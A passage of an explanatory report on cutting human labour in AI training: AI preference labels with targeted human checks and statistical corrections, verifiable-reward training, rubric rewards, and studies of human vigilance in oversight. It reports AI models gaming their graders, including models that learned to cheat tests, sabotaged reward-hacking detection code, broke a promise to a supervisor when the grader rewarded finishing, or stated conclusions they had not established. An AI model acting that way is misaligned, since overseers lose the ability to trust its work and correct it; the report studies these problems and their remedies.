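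They then trained language models on the different sets of labels. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared their answers with those of a model that had had no preference training:

| Source of the training labels | Wins, conversations | Wins, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

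Xu and colleagues conclude that their method matches full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the effort, and can produce better models. Their experiment simulated the human judgments with labels already stored in the dataset. Before running it, the researchers had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which changed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels.

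They altered the labels because the originals contain many mistakes, which tend to fall among the doubtful pairs that the method sends to people. Models trained on the altered labels also did better on conversations, winning 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for models trained on the originals. But the alteration probably makes the method look better than it is. One reward model removed the human judgments that are hard for a reward model to fit, and RLTHF then used another reward model to recover the rest. Real people would probably disagree with one another most on the pairs that RLTHF selects.

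The 6% to 7% is also a share of labels, and hard pairs probably take longer to judge. If they take twice as long as an average pair, labeling them would take 12% to 14% of the time needed to label every pair, which would still be a large saving. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, cite an estimate of $0.67 per human preference label, compared with about $0.005 for scoring an example with GPT-4o. At those prices, human labels for all 161,000 conversation pairs would cost about $108,000. Human labels on 6% of the pairs and AI labels on all of them would cost about $7,300.

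Another way to extend a small set of labels is to train a small classifier, or probe, on a language model's internal activity and use it to label the remaining pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared models trained on such labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels. In a small test with human judges, the probe-labelled model won 76.2% of comparisons under one training method but did worse than the model trained on original labels under another, which was more sensitive to wrong labels. A saving in labels measured with one training method may therefore not hold for another.

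### Why targeted checks can't measure the error rate

Random selection is a poor way to find errors. If a quarter of the AI's labels are wrong and people check and correct a random 6% of all labels, 23.5% are still wrong. People spend three quarters of their time confirming labels that were already right. This is why random relabelling helped so little in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Checking a random sample of labels gives an estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose an AI has labelled 100,000 pairs and 20% of the labels are wrong. People who check a random 1,000 will find about 200 errors, and can estimate the overall rate at about 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. If they check the 1,000 most doubtful pairs instead, they might correct 600 errors, three times as many. But that 60% error rate doesn't apply to the other 99,000 pairs, so they still wouldn't know how many errors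 remain.

Targeted selection also misses errors that follow a consistent pattern. If GPT-4o's labels systematically favor longer answers, the reward model learns the same bias. Pairs where the longer answer is worse then get large positive gaps and go straight into the next training set as reliable examples. RLTHF's one safeguard is to have humans check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from this supposedly reliable region, before the first round. This check should reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but may miss a modest bias.

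Selection can favour doubtful pairs and still allow an unbiased estimate if every pair has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. A checked pair that had a 50% chance then counts twice in the estimate, and one that had a 1% chance counts 100 times. Under RLTHF's cut-offs, most pairs have no chance of being checked, so weighting can't correct the estimate. A project could instead spend most of its budget on doubtful pairs and set aside a few hundred random checks to measure the remaining errors.

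### Correcting biased labels with a small human sample

A random human sample can also correct conclusions drawn from AI labels, without anyone finding the individual errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version, known as prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the average of the AI's labels on a large set of examples. On a separate random sample of m examples, Ŷⱼ is the AI's label for example j and Yⱼ is the person's. The sum measures how much too high or too low the AI's labels are on average, and the formula subtracts this from p̂.

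For example, suppose an AI judge compares two chatbots on 100,000 questions and prefers chatbot A on 60% of them. On a random sample of 1,000 other questions, the AI prefers A on 61% and people prefer A on 52%. The AI overrates A by 9 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 questions is 60 − 9 = 51%. The two chatbots may therefore be equally good, even though A looked clearly better from the AI's labels alone.

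The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the AI is, but its precision depends on how often the AI and people disagree. If n is the number of examples that only the AI labels and d is the share of examples on which they disagree, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − bias²)/m

where p is the share of A's wins according to the AI, and the bias is the average difference between the AI's labels and people's. With a large n, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part. For 100,000 AI labels, 1,000 human ones, two equally good chatbots and no overall bias, the formula gives:

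| How often the AI and people disagree | Margin of error (95%) | Human labels that would give the same margin without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.4 points | 4,800 |
| 10% | ±2.0 points | 2,400 |
| 25% | ±3.1 points | 1,000 |
| 32% | ±3.5 points | 780 |

At 25% disagreement, the 100,000 AI labels add nothing to the 1,000 human ones, and above that they make the estimate worse. Current models can exceed this rate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labeled comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and agreed with people's choices only 68.34% of the time, a disagreement rate of about 32%.

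One remedy is to give the AI labels less weight. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a variant called PPI++ that adjusts this weight. If the AI disagrees with people 32% of the time in the example above, the best weight is about 0.36, and the 1,000 human labels combined with the AI labels then give an estimate as precise as about 1,150 human labels would alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* instead filters the AI labels, using a classifier that predicts whether a person would agree with each one. With either method, most of the estimate's precision still comes from the human labels unless the AI judge agrees with people very often.

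Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to training. A language model that minimises its loss on AI labels learns the AI's preferences. The corrected loss is

average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI's label − loss with the person's label)

The second average covers a smaller set of pairs that have both labels. The weight w adjusts for the answers in that set possibly coming from a different model, and is 1 if the same model wrote both sets. Suppose the AI prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people prefer it in only 50%. The first average then pushes the model towards long answers. The second contains the same push, measured on pairs where the human labels don't support it, so subtracting it cancels the bias across the whole training set. Mixing the human labels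 in with the AI labels would only dilute the bias.

Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. Apart from a term for errors in w, the limit shrinks in proportion to

√(v/N) + √(vν/n)

where N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n the number of human-labelled ones, v a measure of the model's flexibility, and ν how often the AI and people disagree. If a better AI judge reduces disagreement from 40% to 10%, the second part halves. Without a better judge, halving it would take four times as many human labels.

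To test the method, they took datasets with labels they treated as correct, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad AI judge, and restored the correct labels on a random 20% of pairs. The last row of the table shows a different test, in which a small language model played the AI judge and a much larger one played the human. These two agreed on 62% of pairs. The figures are the share of comparisons each trained model won:

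| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | Correct labels on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarising posts | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Answering questions | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Answering questions, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction undid most of the damage from bad labels in the first three tests, but only about 60% of it in the last. The last test is probably the most realistic, since a real judge's errors tend to lean in one direction, unlike random reversals. None of these experiments collected new human judgments. The labels treated as human came from old datasets or other language models, and AI judges or classifiers also picked the winners.

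The correction won't work if people label only the pairs that a method like RLTHF selects. The AI makes far more errors on those pairs than on the rest, so subtracting their average error would overcorrect the whole dataset. The weight w can't fix this, because it works only if every kind of pair in the AI-labelled set had some chance of being labelled by people. Xia and colleagues leave actively chosen labels to future work. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* gives a method for one such case, ranking language models when earlier votes determine which two models people compare next.

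All these corrections treat the human label as correct. If Xu and colleagues were right to reverse a quarter of the conversation labels, correcting the AI's labels with a random sample of the original human labels would shift them towards people's mistakes as well as their preferences.

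## Reward from automatic checkers, and the human work behind it

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, so training needs neither human labels nor a model's predictions of them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks as the reward. But people have to supply the problems and the checks beforehand, and intervene if the model learns to pass the checks without solving the problems.

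### Scoring answers against one another

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a language model called R1-Zero that learned to reason this way. The researchers skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked examples. For each problem, training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checked them. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on a set of test cases.
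3. Each answer earned one reward for being correct and another for keeping the reasoning and the final answer in separate, marked sections.
4. The algorithm made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates the advantage of answer i from its reward rᵢ and the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

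Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct, so that 4 earn 1 for accuracy and 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer a result is within its group, the more it counts:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
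|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The group's average replaces a value function. The same advantage applies to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer, and R1-Zero's answers could be up to 65,536 tokens long. A faulty step in a correct answer therefore gets as much credit as the rest.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates with 32 problems in each, generating about 16 answers per problem, or 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. The researchers used no reward models for these problems because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

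If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. When the model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance of this is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance is 19% for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, and 85% for one that it solves 1% of the time. People therefore have to find problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves.

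In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this limit by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quote. A model that initially produced the quote about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 updates, then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Rewarding partial progress, such as text that more closely resembled the quote, could teach a model something it almost never did at first.

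Some models get better at mathematics when their rewards are random. Clay and colleagues explain that a model often produces the right answer already, and on a narrow set of problems random rewards can reinforce whichever answer it gives most often. On a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made models worse. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a checker works, so somebody has to test the checker separately.

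### The work that comes first

DeepSeek's researchers collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites, which don't publish the tests they use. A language model wrote programs to generate new tests. The researchers threw out tests that gave wrong results for submissions known to be correct, then kept only those that exposed flaws in submissions known to be wrong. This filtering was possible only because contestants had already written the submissions and the websites had judged them.

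The checkers also didn't measure qualities that people cared about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. The researchers also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

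R1 also had to answer open-ended questions, which have no answer key, so the researchers went back to using reward models for those. They trained one on 66,000 comparisons judged by another language model, and a second on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

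Each task for an agent that works on a computer requires an environment, not just a question with a known answer. The environment includes a copy of the software, the files and tools for the job, and a program that inspects the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

Whether an environment saves labour depends on how often developers use it. R1-Zero's training went through its problems 1.6 times with 16 answers each time, or about 26 per problem. If an engineer took five hours to build one task, which is only a guess, the work would come to almost 12 minutes per answer. A person could probably judge many of the answers faster than that. Developers avoid this work when they use competition problems, which somebody else has already written. A purpose-built environment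 makes more sense if developers reuse it in many runs, or if a person would need hours to judge its results.

Designers also have to prevent the model from copying the answer. In *Hide to Guide*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to help a small model by showing it a stronger model's full solutions during training. It averaged 41.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 47.6% after otherwise the same training without the solutions. The researchers think it earned its rewards by copying. When they blanked out the numbers in the solutions and left the explanations, accuracy rose to 50.3%. A program did all the blanking in 37 seconds, but the researchers first had to decide what to hide in each field: numbers in mathematics, code in programming, and names in web searches.

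### A rubric from a hundred expert judgments

Experts can also write down what makes an answer good, so that a language model can score answers by their criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried this at the investment company Vanguard. They trained a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search program would find the right documents.

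Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2 by a language model:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps important names, numbers and dates | 0.25 |
| Adds specific search terms | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, well-formed query | 0.15 |

The rubric score is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, each divided by 2. A rewrite with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0 gets 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.725. Before training, the researchers compared the language model's scores with expert grades they had held back. The final reward combined the rubric score with a search score, which was higher when passages containing the answer appeared near the top of the results.

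They trained with GRPO, using eight rewrites per question, and compared several rewards:

| Reward | Groups in which rewards differed | Questions with the answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

With a pass-or-fail reward, more than 90% of groups gave no training signal, and the trained model did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. The graded search score mostly fixed this lack of signal but did not improve on the original questions. The rubric hardly increased the number of useful groups, so its benefit must have come mainly from what it rewarded. Two language models not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher.

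During training on about 79,000 questions, roughly 100 expert judgments shaped the rewards of some 632,000 rewrites, or about 6,300 rewrites per judgment. Bansal and colleagues warn that any bias or blind spot in these judgments can also spread to the trained model.

The method is meant for fields without an answer key, but the experiment used a public set of general questions with known answers, and the search score depended on those answers. The results therefore show that expert criteria can improve an existing automatic reward, but they are weaker evidence of how well a rubric would work where no such reward exists.

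### When passing the check becomes the goal

A language model that writes software can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, much as the Road Runner agent scored points by dying. Group-relative scoring makes this worse on hard problems. If 15 genuine attempts fail and one exploit passes, the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. If the problem can't be solved legitimately, perhaps because its environment is broken, only exploits can earn the reward.

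*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how reward hacking affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's real training that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those environments. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover this in ordinary training.

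A model that cheats may have learned only a few tricks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

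The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

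R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model follows the grader. The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

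They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
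|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents. Its honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. On neutral questions about programming style, the models' preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, while their preferences between users, leaders and an invented EU law changed little. A separate model trained to cheat on tests scored 86 points on the measure of following the grader, compared with 33 for the original.

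Other models have not shown the same pattern. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. For *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Perhaps the problem appears mainly in larger models, or after longer or more varied training.

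Varied training may encourage reward-seeking because a trick that works in one environment isn't rewarded in the others. Suppose a run has 10,000 rewarded attempts, split evenly among environments that each have their own trick. With ten environments, each trick can be rewarded at most 1,000 times. With a thousand, each can be rewarded at most ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader checks could still be rewarded all 10,000 times.

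A simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, supports this argument. In it, reward-seeking takes over once training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, this is a problem for developers, because training on a wider range of tasks is also the usual remedy for an AI that has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow range. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

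### Stepping in on a whole run

A person who intervenes in RLVR usually changes the conditions for all later answers instead of judging a single one. For example, after 8,200 updates, R1-Zero's researchers doubled the maximum length of its answers, and accuracy and length both jumped. The change affected the remaining 2,200 updates, or about 1.1 million answers, and a mistake at that point would have affected just as many.

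People have to look at what the model is doing to know when to step in, since a score can rise for the wrong reasons. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had 81,000 records, too many to read, so they used a small language model to summarise the strategy in each one and a program to sort the summaries into 14 types. This showed how the strategies changed during training.

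People reading a model's output can still miss a problem that the model doesn't put into words. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic monitored a model's internal activity during training. In about 5% of sampled attempts, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

When people do find reward hacking, they can repair the grader. Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other AI models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how alarming its findings were, then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. In these runs, it learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then replaced these rewards with a language model that compared two investigations of the same target and chose the better one. They also made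 half of the targets harmless, so that false alarms would lower the model's reward. The model trained with the repaired grader scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model, and almost never accused a harmless target.

Developers may also have to remove an environment. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not revealed how severe a model's misbehaviour could be. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It has also renewed its work to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

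Changing the instructions can help even if the reward stays the same. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in those environments. It still learned to cheat there, but its misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared, presumably because it no longer learned to break rules to earn rewards. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy, since later work found that it can still have undesirable effects on other behaviour.

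Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can go back to one from before a problem began. If they inspect a run like R1-Zero's every 1,000 updates, a problem that starts at a random moment will continue for an average of 500 updates, or 256,000 answers, before anyone looks. Going back discards the training done since the checkpoint, and the model can find the same exploit again unless someone fixes the reward.

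*Interactive Training* (2025) describes open-source software for making such changes while a run continues. A person or an AI agent can use a control program to adjust the learning settings, change the training data or load an earlier checkpoint. This makes it quicker to act on a problem, but also easier to change a run before anyone understands what is wrong with it.

Automatic alarms could reduce how often people need to check on training. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, lists tripwires for detecting reward hacking among its unresolved questions. AI agents can already propose some fixes. Anthropic had agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour through further training. The early results were promising, but Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning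 on other tasks.

Agents are also taking over the monitoring of training runs. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring tasks they received, though this figure doesn't measure the share of faulty runs they caught.

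## How well people watch when they seldom have to act

Most ways of supervising an agent depend on a person noticing the rare moments when they need to intervene. Researchers who train agents seldom measure how often supervisors miss these moments, so the best evidence comes from other monitoring work, such as test driving, radar operation and X-ray screening.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

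The operator had to watch the road and the car's behaviour, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet. She had completed a three-week training course and had travelled this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
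| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, so an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Continues towards the pedestrian | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
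| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The operator had about one second. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

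The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means poor monitoring of an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. An operator is more likely to miss a failure when the system works better. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control three seconds after the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging. She could respond to an alarm, but her main job was to notice trouble without one.

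Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of the operator in the crash, who had recently received a performance award.

Other decisions had made the car more dependent on her attention. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it test more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash. Uber's own software delayed hard braking by one second because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent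 manoeuvres. They expected the operator to deal with a real emergency.

### Attention over a long watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive without making mistakes. A modern version in *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* takes 33 minutes, during which a dot moves about a thousand times and makes 32 double jumps.

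*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments on vigilance. Mackworth found that performance clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why people report fewer signals as a watch goes on. They may become less able to tell signals from everything else, or they may demand more evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations:

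share of signals reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of non-signals reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here d′ is the person's sensitivity, c is their criterion (how much evidence they demand), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose d′ is 2.5. With a criterion of 0, the person reports 89% of signals and 11% of non-signals. If the criterion rises to 1, the figures fall to 60% and 1%. The person's sensitivity is unchanged, but they now miss 40% of signals instead of 11%.

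Klein and Feltmate find that the criterion usually rises during a watch. The evidence on sensitivity is mixed, partly because measured sensitivity can appear to fall when false alarms are already close to zero. People may also stop looking, as the Tempe operator did. They then report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a higher criterion or lower sensitivity. The right remedy depends on the cause, because lowering the criterion doesn't help someone who has stopped looking.

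### When the event is rare

Rarity also makes people miss a larger share of targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

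Most of those experiments put a target in 2% to 5% of images, far more often than many overseers would see one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The overseer in the Atari experiment vetoed about 0.6% of observations in Pong at first, and dangerous actions later fell to about 0.001%. Rarity may also have contributed to the mislabelled frames in the Road Runner Blocker's training data.

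However, laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem for overseers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only with such feedback. People who label an agent's behaviour usually get no feedback, but a live overseer gets something similar, because when they do nothing, the robot nearly always carries on normally.

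Without feedback, people can drift in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time. As one category became rare, people started to include borderline items in it. Someone who labels an improving agent's behaviour could similarly start to mark as failures what they would have accepted earlier.

### Taking over after passive watching

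An overseer who notices trouble still has to understand the situation and decide what to do. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people whose navigation task had been automated with an expert system. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Its likely causes include fading skills, poor vigilance and the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

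How much control people kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore explored ways to divide a task between a person and a computer that keep the person involved. But keeping the person involved saves less labour, since they are not free to do something else.

The problem may partly explain why robot operators' corrections vary so much in quality. It also applies when a robot decides when to call for help, because the operator may not know what led to the call. A robot arm can often wait while the operator works this out, but a moving car usually cannot.

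### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents can also choose between approving every action and intervening occasionally. Their habits are only indirect evidence about training, because they are supervising an agent's work rather than training it.

Requiring people to approve every action doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, needs approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93%. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test would be how many harmful requests people approved.

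For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and through Anthropic's programming interface. Blockchain News gives the main figures for Claude Code:

| Users | Sessions with every action approved automatically | Turns in which users interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New | about 20% | about 5% |
| Experienced | more than 40% | about 9% |

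Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions individually and instead let the agent work until something looks wrong. Their higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they supervise better, because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The Decoder also mentions that experienced users may set more ambitious tasks, which would give them more to interrupt. Because manual approval is the default, some of the move away from individual approval may come from people adjusting their settings, according to the study text reprinted by The Greek Courier. None of these figures measures how many of the agent's mistakes users missed.

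### Reviewing without a clock

A person who reviews recordings or written answers can pause, look again and stop when tired. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the person reading it moves on. People who compare clips or check sampled decisions therefore avoid the main difficulty of live watching.

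Expert radiologists also have difficulty finding rare targets. In the study reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

Random checks have the same weakness. In the earlier example, a rare failure came up for review once every 27 years on average. If the reviewer recognised only 60% of such failures, the average wait to catch one would be about 46 years. Methods that send people the most doubtful cases have an advantage because errors are common among the cases people see.

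The question people are asked may also matter. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in another experiment that also asked whether the chosen item was a target. Choosing the better of two clips is more like picking an item than like deciding whether to veto an action, so rarity may affect comparisons less than vetoes. This would need to be tested with clips of agents.

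### Testing the remedies

**Planted test cases** make targets less rare. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among shapes like an L. Of the 250 ordinary trials, 10% contained a T. About half of the students also had 50 extra trials mixed in, all containing a T, with feedback after each. These students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials than the others did, and false alarms stayed rare.

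The planted trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from this apparent increase in frequency, not from the feedback. If real dangers were almost absent, reaching 25% would take one planted danger for every three real cases. Fewer planted dangers might also help, but the extra labour could still be large.

The benefit was also narrow. When students looked for two kinds of target, planted cases helped them mainly with the kind planted more often. An agent in training may fail in a way nobody has thought to plant. Planted examples of ordinary Road Runner deaths, for instance, might not have helped an overseer notice an agent waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner.

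Planted test cases can measure how attentively people watch. Many countries require airport scanners to insert images of fictitious weapons into the scans of passengers' bags, and screeners who miss too many may have to retrain. The same technique could be used to estimate the share of an agent's failures that its overseer catches, at least for familiar kinds of failure.

A second person sometimes helps. Uber put a second operator back in its cars after the crash. In laboratory searches, using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect in some experiments but not in others. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases worked no better than having two people read each image. A second reader roughly doubles the labour.

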